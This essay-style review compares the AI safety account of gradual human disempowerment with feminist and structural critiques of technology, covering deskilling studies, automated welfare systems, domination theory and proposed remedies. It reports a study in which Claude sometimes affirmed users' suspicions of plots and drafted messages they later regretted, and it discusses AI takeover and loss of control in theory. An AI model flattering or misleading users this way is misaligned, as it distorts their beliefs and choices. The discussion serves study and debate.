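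The compositors' speed on the old keyboard was now worthless, while women who worked as typists already had the skill the new one required. The machine therefore moved the advantage from one group of workers to another. Cockburn argued that the men had always defined skill partly by keeping women away from it. Women gained less than the technology allowed, because the union bargained to keep the new keyboards for its members. That arrangement lasted until employers felt strong enough to break it. In 1986 Rupert Murdoch moved his newspapers to a new plant at Wapping in east London and dismissed more than 5,000 striking print workers. Cockburn's interviews are good evidence of what the change meant to the men, but they cannot measure how much ability anyone lost.

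### Doctors with and without the software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel looking for growths that could become cancerous. A standard test of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a common type of such growth. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, but continued to do some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared the doctors' unaided performance before and after the change. In the three months before the software arrived, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The results appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, and Zhou (2025) reviews them in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

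Anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. Zhou notes that the patients differed somewhat, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only this one study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

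A later Norwegian trial produced contrary evidence. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With software | After |
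|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the less experienced doctors did about as well after using the software as before. For experienced doctors, all the differences could be due to chance. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using the software in other examinations at the time. If so, doctors who are used to a prompt may look less carefully when it is missing and recover once they stop expecting it, which would mean they had picked up a bad habit rather than lost a skill.

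The trial was too small to settle the matter. For experienced doctors, the plausible range includes detection rates as low as about 23%, and a drop to that level would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Nobody in either study had learned the job with the software from the first day, as the next generation of doctors may.

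Patients might reasonably accept some loss of doctors' unaided skill in return for better results. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with the software and 36.7% without it. This exchange is a good one as long as the software keeps working and someone can tell when it fails.

### Losing a say without losing a skill

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, fears that people will lose much more general abilities, including critical thinking and caring for others. His argument is philosophical, and he relies on other researchers for evidence. In one survey he cites of 319 people who used AI at work, those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. But such self-reports cannot show that anyone had become worse at it.

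Krook's more original claim is that people would lose their autonomy even to an AI that always acted in their interests. As its advice improved, ignoring it would mean accepting worse results, and he expects institutions to start preferring its decisions to people's own. He compares this to conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over an adult's affairs. The singer Britney Spears was under a conservatorship from 2008 to 2021, and her father controlled her money, her work and her daily schedule.

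Spears is an awkward example of benevolent rule, since her father drew a salary from her estate and she told the court she wanted her life back. She continued to tour and perform complicated routines throughout, so she kept her skill even though she had lost her say in decisions. Krook describes a free person as one who is not subject to someone else's arbitrary power, which is very close to what structural critics mean by freedom from domination. By that standard, if the ward cannot refuse, it makes little difference how kind the guardian is or how able the ward remains. Krook's worry about deskilling is separate, and matters to domination mainly because people who have lost a skill may find it too hard to refuse.

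### A million and a half conversations

Some people voluntarily ask a chatbot to run their lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their co-authors Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud also helped to write "Gradual Disempowerment". Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

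AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one step of a human rater's. That is a lenient standard, since a one-step error can turn a mild case into a moderate one.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, most often because Claude agreed with something the user already suspected, such as a plot by relatives or intelligence agencies. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development. Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users had apparently adopted a distorted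 belief in 0.048% of conversations, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that did not fit their values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because few people go back to a chatbot to say they regret its advice.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to others. If companies train chatbots on such ratings, they may be rewarding the behaviour that misleads people, much as Christiano feared for whole institutions. Moderate and severe cases also became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the people leaving ratings may have changed. The study also does not compare Claude with the friends, horoscopes and internet forums that people might otherwise have consulted.

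The paper's definition of disempowerment also leaves out what structural critics care about most. Sharma and colleagues write that a prisoner can be empowered within the limits of the situation by understanding it and acting on their own values. McGairk understood her situation and knew what she wanted, so by this definition Indiana had not disempowered her. Conversely, someone with false beliefs about a love affair could count as disempowered while having a great deal of influence over the government.

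Sharma and colleagues suggest that their findings might connect to gradual disempowerment because teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone before AI systems replace people outright. If AI distorts the judgement of those teams, important work could drift away from human values. The study's data do not test this. The conversations most like paid technical work had the lowest rates, partly because the study looked for value-laden decisions, which come up less often in programming than in romance.

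### The people behind the system

When agencies automate their services, some of the work often moves to people who are not on their payroll. In Indiana about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to private call centres. Librarians in Muncie faced queues of desperate applicants and trained volunteers to help them. Helping could mean reading out questions about a stranger's mental health and typing in the answers. Florida set up a similar system in 2004, cut its welfare staff by 40% and relied on more than 3,000 community organisations that got little or no money for the work.

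Researchers have found the same pattern in technology companies. *Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, describes people hired through online platforms to label images, review posts and handle whatever the software cannot. The writer Astra Taylor calls the pretence that machines do such work "fauxtomation". In 2024 *The Information* reported that Amazon's checkout-free shops had relied on about 1,000 people in India, who reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon disputed the report.

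If this is typical, institutions still need people, and the implicit alignment that Kulveit and colleagues describe has not disappeared. But these workers, like the scattered data labellers O'Gieblyn describes, would find it hard to organise. A caseworker in a county office knew the clients and could discuss cases with colleagues, whereas a call centre worker sees one task at a time. A safety researcher can reply that firms hire these workers only for what software cannot yet do, so their numbers should shrink as it improves. Examples of hidden work from 2007 or 2022 are weak evidence against that prediction.

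An essay for the Social Science Research Council describes a surge of bills since 2025 with "human-in-the-loop" provisions, which require a person to take part in automated decisions. This requirement does little if that person cannot overrule the system. The Dutch officials who checked flagged parents were in the loop, but they did not know why the model had flagged anyone. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already pointed out another problem, that automation leaves operators with the rare, hard cases and takes away the routine practice that would prepare them.

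### From a lost case to a lost vote

In all these welfare cases, governments eventually gave way. About 500 people came to the meeting in Muncie in May 2008, and Daniels later admitted that the plan had been a "flawed concept". The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare scandal in January 2021, and Australia held a royal commission. Voters, journalists and judges still had some power over the government, and this helped people who were powerless in their own cases. Getting governments to give way took years, though, and the Dutch prime minister's party came first again in the election two months after he resigned.

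People inside the institutions helped as well. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, wrote a memo concluding that it had acted unlawfully and should compensate parents. Her superiors did not act on the memo, but it later became important evidence against them. If the agency had automated her job, no such memo would have existed unless somebody had designed the system to write and keep one.

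There is some evidence that such losses can reduce political influence. In 2005 Tennessee removed about 170,000 adults from Medicaid. Jake Haselswerdt and Jamila Michener found that voter turnout then fell more in counties where more people had lost coverage. But replacing caseworkers with a system need not have this effect. In 1999 Joe Soss compared Americans on cash assistance, whose caseworkers had wide power over them, with people on disability insurance, which followed more predictable rules. Those on cash assistance more often concluded that government would not listen to them and were less likely to vote. A consistent system that gave its reasons might therefore leave people with more political confidence than a caseworker did.

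Indiana's rollout would allow a similar test for automation, because 59 counties had IBM's system and 33 did not at the time of the November 2008 presidential election. If turnout among poor residents fell in the automated counties relative to the others, that would be evidence that people who lose a caseworker also lose political influence. But the test would still cover people whom politicians could already safely neglect, whereas gradual disempowerment is supposed to affect nearly everyone.

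## Who loses power, who gains it and what would restore it

Structural critics say that women, racialised groups, workers and colonised peoples lose power, whereas in the gradual disempowerment account "humanity" loses it. It is less obvious who gains power when a whole species loses it than when one group loses it to another.

### Losing power without a master

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three things that AI could do to people. It could dominate them, which Bales defines as having illegitimate power over them. (A basketball coach whose players accept his authority has power over them but does not dominate them.) It could incapacitate them by taking away their power to feed and house themselves, make friends and build good lives. And it could disenfranchise humanity, so that humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation.

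When one party has "power over" another, the other is disempowered, but everyone's "power to" do things can grow at once. If a researcher cures cancer, she becomes rich, her patients become healthy, and all of them can do more than before. Bales points out that some arguments for AI risk overlook this distinction. They show that AI systems would seek the power to achieve their goals and conclude that humans would lose power, which does not follow.

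People can also lose the power to do things without anyone gaining power over them. If many AI systems each took a modest amount of land and energy, together they could leave people without enough, even if none of them ever gave anyone an order. Bales mentions such cumulative effects mainly in his notes, because his subject is AI systems that actively seize power. But these effects are very close to the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

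*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. For example, a farmer who has a good harvest but cannot cook still fails to achieve the goal of eating. On this definition, people could lose control if AI badly disrupted the things they care about, even if no AI gained control. The paper also treats control as relative, so the same event can leave one group in control and another without it.

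The phrase "humanity loses control" fits their definition awkwardly, because a group can set goals only if it has some way of deciding on them, and humanity as a whole has hardly any. The United Nations General Assembly can pass resolutions, but it can rarely enforce them. Particular governments, companies and publics now hold most of the control that humanity could lose, in very unequal amounts.

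Bales also gives a reason to doubt that AI systems would go on dominating people. They would have a motive to direct people only while they were strong enough to do so and still needed human labour or feared human resistance. He calls this range of abilities the "Goldilocks zone", and he is not sure that it exists. Haraway's low-paid workers are in something like this zone, since firms need them and therefore control them. Once AI systems no longer needed or feared people, people would face neglect and could starve.

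### Owners, machines or nobody

If people lose influence, the gain could go to the owners of AI and the governments that use it. Owners gain when money that used to pay wages becomes profit. Governments gain because AI officials, if they stay under control, do not build their own power bases or refuse orders on principle. Kulveit and colleagues list these among the reasons states would want AI officials. Structural critics can explain such gains with existing theory. *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) describes landlords who use software to rate tenants on eviction records, arrest records and credit scores. Tenants have no comparable tool to find out how often a landlord has evicted people unfairly.

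AI systems themselves could also gain power. Kulveit and colleagues think that debate has focused on a small group of humans becoming too powerful and has neglected this possibility. Some AI systems might in effect own themselves, for instance as companies that have no human shareholders and spend their profits on more computing. Human owners as a class would then lose power too. Structural critics have had little reason to theorise about this, because only people gained power in the cases they studied.

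Some people may also lose power without anyone gaining it, which theorists in the Marxist tradition call impersonal domination. Karl Marx observed that workers can leave any particular employer but must still work for someone, so economic relations compel them silently, without a master's orders. The philosopher Søren Mau took up the idea in *Mute Compulsion* (2023). Competition compels employers as well, since a mill owner who pays double the going wage may go bankrupt. Everyone is subject to a process that no one controls, though the mill owner is far more comfortable in it than the worker. Of the ideas in the structural tradition, this one is the closest to Critch's production web.

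Philip Pettit, a prominent theorist of domination, holds that only agents can dominate. On his view, an impersonal force such as a drought can reduce people's choices without dominating them. There is also a political objection. Legislatures write the rules of markets and owners lobby legislatures, so saying that nobody is in control can be convenient for the people who benefit.

The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke argues that a mugging is a crime but not domination if the police would take the victim's complaint seriously. It is domination if the victim belongs to a group that the police ignore, because the way society is arranged has left the victim without recourse. Her argument seems to imply that software can dominate only members of groups that are already oppressed.

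Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, accepts much of this but rejects that conclusion. Automated decisions now reach nearly everyone through hospitals, banks, courts and public offices, and nobody can opt out of all of these. She traces the domination to an economic order that lets companies develop and release such systems with few restrictions. Everyone subject to these systems is therefore exposed to domination, including people who are not marginalised.

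Maas thus shows that a structural critique can be about nearly everybody. But she still contrasts "affected" people with the "shapers" who develop and deploy the systems. If AI systems took over that work, people would still be affected, but none of them would be shapers.

### Injustice with and without a culprit

The American philosopher Iris Marion Young explained how a society can wrong people even when no individual has. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she distinguished oppression, which keeps people from developing and using their abilities, from domination, which keeps them from taking part in decisions about the rules they live under (see Naudts, 2024, *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*). Her concept of domination is broader than Pettit's because people can be dominated without a master if they are excluded from those decisions.

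Iris Marion Young described five forms of oppression: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. Marginalised people, she wrote, are those "the system of labour cannot or will not use". Her examples included old and disabled people, single mothers, and young people who could not find a first job. Young suspected that marginalisation was the most dangerous of the five, since people with no useful part in society could face severe deprivation or even extermination. She also thought that a comfortable income would not cure their uselessness and loss of self-respect. Her account, which was not about AI, describes something close to both absolute and relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues predict, in effect, that nearly everyone will become marginal in Young's sense.

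Young's later work concerned structural injustice. Himmelreich and Lim's *AI and Structural Injustice* retells her story of Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer has bought her building. She cannot afford a flat near her job, so she finds one 45 minutes away and buys a car to commute. Then the new landlord asks for three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has, and she and her children face homelessness. The developer, the landlords and the car dealer may all have treated her decently and legally. Young concluded that everyone who takes part in such a process shares a responsibility to change it, even if no one is to blame.

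The political theorist Maeve McKeown thought this let powerful people off too lightly. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) sets out her three kinds of structural injustice. Pure structural injustice results from many people's acceptable actions, without ill intent or anyone exploiting the situation. Avoidable structural injustice occurs when powerful agents could change the structure but don't, and McKeown's example is homelessness, which rich states could end. Deliberate structural injustice occurs when powerful agents keep the structure in place for their own gain, as clothing multinationals do when they threaten to leave a country unless its wages stay low.

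Branford and Kraft apply this to benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI developers compete. No one planned the race for high scores, and most researchers mean well, but the richest laboratories benefit from it and could change it. Branford and Kraft therefore call its harms avoidable.

Gradual disempowerment resembles a pure case because it needs no deliberate scheme, but some of Kulveit and colleagues' own examples involve deliberate action, such as AI companies resisting regulation to protect future profits. They also believe that intervention is still possible, which makes the process avoidable for anyone with the power to intervene. It would become a pure case later, when nobody could stop it. Homelessness has no such deadline, since a rich state that ignores it this year can still end it next year. "Nobody intended the result" is therefore a poor excuse for a company or government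 that knows of the warning and can act on it now.

Competition weakens that charge but does not remove it. A government may be able to restrain its own companies but not those of rival countries, so it has only part of the capacity that McKeown's definition requires. Several governments together would have more of that capacity, and they can fairly be blamed for not trying.

For Young, injustice arises when social processes routinely privilege some groups and disadvantage others. If AI systems eventually left everybody worse off, including the systems' owners, there would be no privileged group, so the outcome would be hard to call unjust in her sense. The decades leading up to it could still be deeply unjust, because some people would be gaining while others lost.

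### Kind treatment without control

Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a person is free only if nobody can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, that is, without having to take account of their interests and views. A slave with a gentle owner is unfree even when the owner lets him do as he likes.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, responds to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He argues that power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest it effectively, and that their ultimate check on a government is their ability to overthrow it. A superintelligent AI could defeat any such attempt. Even an AI guaranteed to want to serve people would dominate them, because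 it could harm them if it wanted to. Sparrow compares their position to that of many women and employees, who learn to anticipate the moods of someone with power over them.

The philosopher Morgan Luck disagrees with Sparrow. In Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, he accepts the republican premise that a friendly super-AI would reduce people's freedom, but argues that this loss would not make the arrangement bad if the right kind of agent were responsible for it. That agent would give people as much freedom as possible while still being able to interfere for good reasons. His reply has some force, since most people would accept some loss of freedom to prevent great harm. But it relies on people recognising the right kind of agent beforehand, because by the time they discovered a mistake, it would be too late to remove the agent.

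Most institutions that hand decisions to AI will not contain a superintelligence, and the republican test is easier to apply to them. A benefits office run entirely by software might pay the right amount on time and never insult anybody. Whether it dominates claimants would still depend on what happens when it makes a mistake. A claimant who can get the reasons for a decision and take them to an independent body that can reverse it may be freer than she was under an overworked caseworker. But if her appeal goes to another copy of the same software, she depends on luck, even if the software has never made a mistake.

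A state could pass this test in each dealing with a citizen and still fail it as a whole. Courts might rule against an AI-run government, but somebody has to make the government comply. In Australia, rulings in individual cases did not stop the unlawful debt scheme. Republican freedom ultimately depends on people being able to make trouble for their rulers by refusing work, taxes or obedience, so republicans too have reason to worry if institutions stop needing people.

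### The case against "humanity" and the case for it

Structural critics can point out that mistakes by automated systems harm some groups more than others. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how ill they were, and its cost predictions were equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the software selected, and would have made up more than 46% without the bias. Himmelreich and Lim use the case to show how social structures can shape an automated system. It is also an example of Christiano's worry about measurable substitutes. Describing it as humans losing control of medicine would leave out that white patients were getting places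 that would otherwise have gone to Black patients.

Klein and D'Ignazio complain that powerful people have warned about hypothetical future harms while women, queer people and people of colour in the field were documenting present ones. They cite LAION, a collection of images and text for training AI. Research teams led by Black women reported racist and pornographic material in such datasets, including images of rape, but LAION withdrew its data only after researchers at Stanford had confirmed the problem. Writing that "humanity" is handing its decisions to machines also makes a data labeller in Kenya as responsible as the executive whose company hires her. And not every loss of human control is bad. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing his grip on a society differs from the end of democratic control.

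The complaint about hypothetical harms is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues than against stories of robot uprisings, because Kulveit and colleagues describe incentives that already exist. They can also argue that a loss of power that included the elite would differ in kind. Whenever people have won concessions from a system, someone with power has been able to give way. Indiana's governor cancelled the state's contract, the Dutch cabinet resigned, and Morocco's king granted part of what women there had asked for. If these leaders had lost control too, there would have been nobody to petition. Slavery and colonial rule ended partly because slaveholders and colonial rulers were people whom others could outnumber, bankrupt or persuade. A loss with no human winner might last through every later generation.

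If humans lost their influence, eventually including owners, the result could be worse than any oppression so far, though present oppression is no less urgent. Owners therefore have a selfish reason to help prevent it. But they would probably lose their influence last and grow richer until they did, so that reason would become pressing only after most other people had lost the means to act. Appeals to a common human interest are therefore unlikely to move owners, who are best placed to stop the process.

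### Comparing the remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy: measuring people's loss of influence, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening the influence of humans, and aligning whole systems of people and machines. Among structural critics, Klein and D'Ignazio base data feminism on seven principles. They ask people who work with data to study how power operates and to push back when it is unjust, to question either/or categories and rankings, and to treat feelings and bodily experience as sources of knowledge. They also want data projects to draw on many points of view, explain the setting the data came from and credit everyone who did the work. In 2024 they proposed two more, on the environment and on consent. Design justice, a movement Costanza-Chock helped build, asks designers to put the people a design directly affects at the centre, and to judge the design by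 its effect on them rather than by the designers' intentions.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. A data feminist would want these figures broken down by group, because an average can stay steady while some people lose nearly everything. Klein and D'Ignazio also warn of a "paradox of exposure", in which the people who would gain most from being counted are in the most danger from it. Whoever sets a widely used measure also gains power over everyone who has to do well on it, as Branford and Kraft show with benchmarks.

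Kulveit and colleagues would limit AI's influence by restricting its ownership of assets and taxing its revenues, partly to subsidise human work in important sectors. They also suggest strengthening people's influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, and through AI "delegates" that argue for a person's interests at machine speed. A structural critic would ask who gets the good delegates, because the remedy could worsen the inequality it is meant to reduce if rich clients can buy better ones.

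D'Ignazio's work with activists who record killings of women across the Americas shows what design justice can achieve. Together they built a tool that finds news reports of these killings, and human rights monitors in many countries now use it. The activists refused to automate the process fully, partly because no general definition fitted every case and partly because they saw the work as a way to honour the dead. Arguments about delegation usually rest on the assumption that people will hand over any task a machine can do well enough, but these activists kept one partly because doing it mattered to them. They were not competing for customers, though, so all they lost by keeping it was time.

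Participation can also be for show. Maas objects that developers usually decide whom to consult and which suggestions to accept, so the people they consult still depend on the developers' goodwill. In her reading, the European Union's AI Act leaves developers the same discretion by recommending that companies involve outsiders "when relevant" or "where appropriate". She wants the law to require an independent specialist in every participatory design process, make developers publish how they responded to the advice, and let participants contest that response. She also suggests changing who owns digital services, including through cooperatives and public bodies that run them at the smallest practical scale.

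Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one yet has a compelling picture of what alignment of a whole society would look like. The other proposals are concrete enough for the intervention test of whether the same remedy would stop both processes.

| Remedy | Domination of particular groups | General loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people help to design the system | Helps if designers have to act on their objections | Little effect, because a fair system can replace people too |
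| Tracking AI's share of income and decisions | Little effect unless the figures cover each group | Helps as an early warning |
| Cooperative or public ownership of AI | Helps, because more people share the gains and the decisions | Partial, because cooperatives also have to compete |
| Limits on AI systems owning assets | Little effect, because human owners keep their power | Helps to keep wealth in human hands |
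| Refusing to build a system | Helps the people it would have harmed | Helps only if competitors refuse too |

Design justice and limits on AI ownership are the most informative entries because each is a targeted remedy that leaves one of the processes almost untouched. Claimants could help design a benefits office that is excellent to use but has no human staff. A law against AI systems owning property would not have helped the patients whom Obermeyer studied. Ownership by workers or the public comes closest to helping with both processes, but a cooperative that keeps its human managers can still lose customers to a company that replaces its own with AI.

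### Putting a person in charge of the decision

Mandatory human oversight is the remedy both sides are most likely to support, so it makes a better test. Suppose a law required a person to approve every automated decision before it took effect.

The law could do a great deal of good in a welfare office. Each case concerns one claimant, so the number of cases cannot grow much faster than the population. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each case and works seven and a half hours a day, an office with 2,000 cases a day needs about 67 reviewers. This costs money, but it does not threaten the office's survival, because claimants cannot leave for a cheaper rival.

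But a human reviewer may know too little to object, like the Dutch officials who checked flagged parents, or may be the source of the unfairness, like the white caseworkers who kept Black families off welfare. Structural critics would therefore have the law also require that the reviewer see the reasons for a decision, have the time and authority to reverse it, and answer to somebody the claimant can reach. Without these conditions, a person would formally approve the decisions, but the system would remain unfair.

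The same law would work poorly among companies that trade with one another through AI, because the number of decisions has no natural limit. If a company made 2,000 decisions a day and that number doubled every year, it would need about 68,000 reviewers after ten years. With about 680, it could check a random 1% and learn whether the system was working on average, but nobody would have approved the other 99%. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast, and on too large a scale, for close oversight, and think reviewing its decisions may require yet more AI. Companies would also have reason to evade the law, and countries without one could grow faster. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think such limits will mostly be stopgaps.

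A law that only human soldiers and police may use weapons would do more against gradual disempowerment than against older kinds of domination. It would keep rulers dependent on people who might disobey, as the Shah's army finally did in February 1979, when it declared itself neutral and let the revolution succeed. But it would not have prevented the Amritsar massacre in 1919, where human soldiers obeyed the order to fire.

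## How far each literature has engaged the other

Safety researchers and structural critics would find it easier to combine their remedies if they read one another's work. A scholar can cite a work in a bibliography, discuss it by explaining its argument, or answer it by giving reasons to accept or reject that argument. Citation is the weakest evidence of engagement, because scholars often cite works they barely use.

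A complete bibliography is enough to confirm that a work does not cite a particular author, but it is harder to be sure that nobody has replied to an argument, because a reply may exist in a book or journal that few people in the other field read.

### What safety researchers cite

Kulveit and colleagues drew on social science about technology. The bibliography of their January 2025 paper includes Dafoe's article on technological determinism, Lipsky on street-level officials, the sociologist Anthony Giddens, and Tarleton Gillespie, who studies how online platforms govern what people see. It does not include Winner, Haraway, Wajcman or Benjamin. Winner's absence is surprising because Dafoe's article discusses him. Winner's 1977 book had already described much of the drift that Kulveit and colleagues feared.

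The work in their bibliography closest to a structural critique is the legal scholar Sue Anne Teo's 2024 article on AI's "slow violence" to human rights. Teo borrowed the phrase from Rob Nixon, who used it for environmental harms, such as toxic waste, that build up out of sight for years and fall mostly on the poor. She argued that AI erodes human rights at three levels. First, human rights law relies on individuals being able to complain, but people often cannot understand what an AI system did to them or hold anybody to account for it. Second, the reasons behind particular rights, such as privacy and freedom of thought, stop fitting the ways AI affects people. Third, even human dignity, on which the whole framework rests, gives little guidance about the new problems.

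Like gradual disempowerment, the process Teo describes is gradual and requires no malicious actor. In her account, however, people lose their protection against power, which could happen even while institutions still needed every one of them. The Indiana applicants whose denial notices explained nothing fit her argument well, but they do not illustrate the loss of economic usefulness on which Kulveit and colleagues base their argument. The citation therefore connects the two literatures without showing that they describe the same mechanism.

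In July 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues presented *Position*, an eleven-page version of the January paper, at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Its abstract mentions no older critics of technology, but abstracts rarely name earlier work, so the conference version may still discuss Winner and the feminists, whom the January paper leaves out.

Later work on gradual disempowerment draws on other social science. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) cites *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), in which Richard Cyert and James March explained how companies make decisions with limited information and competing internal goals. It also cites a 2025 research agenda for "sociotechnical" approaches to AI safety, which David Krueger and Deger Turan, two of the six people who wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", helped write. Organisation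 theory is a sensible source of explanations for why institutions drift, but it addresses who is harmed much less than feminist scholarship does.

### What "structural" means in AI safety

AI safety researchers have their own term, "structural risk", which developed largely apart from structural critique. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe helped establish it in their 2019 *Lawfare* article, *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts had mostly divided the dangers of AI into accidents and deliberate misuse, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that some dangers are neither. They gave the example of AI destabilising nuclear deterrence, which could make war more likely even if every machine works properly and every user wants to keep the peace.

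Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides the risks of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment and leaves structural risks out of scope, on the grounds that each structural risk tends to need its own remedy, and that remedies often require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to supply.

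In a footnote, Shah and colleagues say that most of the harms Critch and Krueger described in 2020 would count as structural, which puts direct precursors of gradual disempowerment outside the paper's scope. They add that technical work can still help, since regulators could draw on better training methods when setting rules for models. That is true, but only if somebody writes the rules. This division of labour is reasonable for a technical paper, though a structural critic could object that Google has a great deal of influence over the institutions to which the paper leaves the problem. The exclusion cannot be due to unfamiliarity with structural arguments, since Dafoe is one of the paper's thirty authors.

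Kilian (2024) discusses structural risk at length in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, published in *AI & Society* in 2026. He describes three kinds. In the first, social conditions make an AI system dangerous, as when competition pushes a company to release a model before testing it. In the second, an AI system changes society, as social media algorithms may have done. In the third, each affects the other. He compares these risks to the history of fossil fuels. Coal and railways made populations and industries grow, polluted the air, and eventually helped countries build and move the weapons of the Second World War. The people who laid the early railways did not plan these effects, just as the Skolt herders Winner describes did not plan to lose their reindeer.

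One of the risks Kilian describes closely resembles gradual disempowerment. Businesses and governments hand decisions to AI to save effort, the AI recommends whatever past choices make most likely, and people's acceptance of the advice then becomes new evidence for it. Over time the range of choices narrows. Kilian supports this partly by calling AI systems inherently deterministic, which is a poor description of chatbots that choose their words with some randomness. But the loop does not depend on determinism, because a system that varies its answers within a narrow range would also narrow people's choices.

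Kilian is one of the few writers to cite both Christiano's post on measurable goals and *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science* by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. But he lists Lazar and Nelson among researchers who study AI as a complex system, whereas their main question was who gets to decide what counts as a risk. Kilian writes with national security officials in mind. He wants institutions to withstand shocks, which they could do without improving the position of the people at the bottom of them.

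Herrera's *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) cites Kilian and draws on more of the critical tradition. Herrera uses a 1996 study of infrastructure by Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder, a classic of STS, to argue that a technology becomes infrastructure when other people organise their work around it and cannot easily replace it. He takes the idea of structural power, the capacity to shape the conditions under which others act, from the political economist Susan Strange. In AI, that power belongs to whoever controls the money, data centres, chips and technical standards. His examples are Spain and Chile, which can use AI everywhere without controlling any of these.

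Herrera's central worry is "structural misalignment", in which investment, technical ability, productivity and government capacity grow at different speeds or on unequal terms. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to describe how well a system serves people, so Herrera's term can mislead readers who know their work. Finance, computing and productivity could grow smoothly together in an economy that no longer needed workers. Herrera would count that as a failure only if the social outcomes he wants governments to watch included people's loss of influence.

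### Why critics reject the existential frame

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Nine days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply. In 2021 they had published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a widely read critique of large language models. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated text and images, but thought fearmongering and hype overshadowed these proposals.

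They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing through exploited workers, the taking of data, floods of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also said that talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from the people and companies responsible, and they blamed this emphasis on longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority. They rejected the suggestion that society must adapt to whatever the laboratories build, writing that the race to train larger models was "not a preordained path" but a series of decisions made for profit.

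Only some of this applies to gradual disempowerment, which does not require an AI with plans of its own. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about concentrated power and about companies that automate for profit. The objection that no outcome is inevitable still applies, and writers on AI safety usually reply that competition limits what any one company or country can choose.

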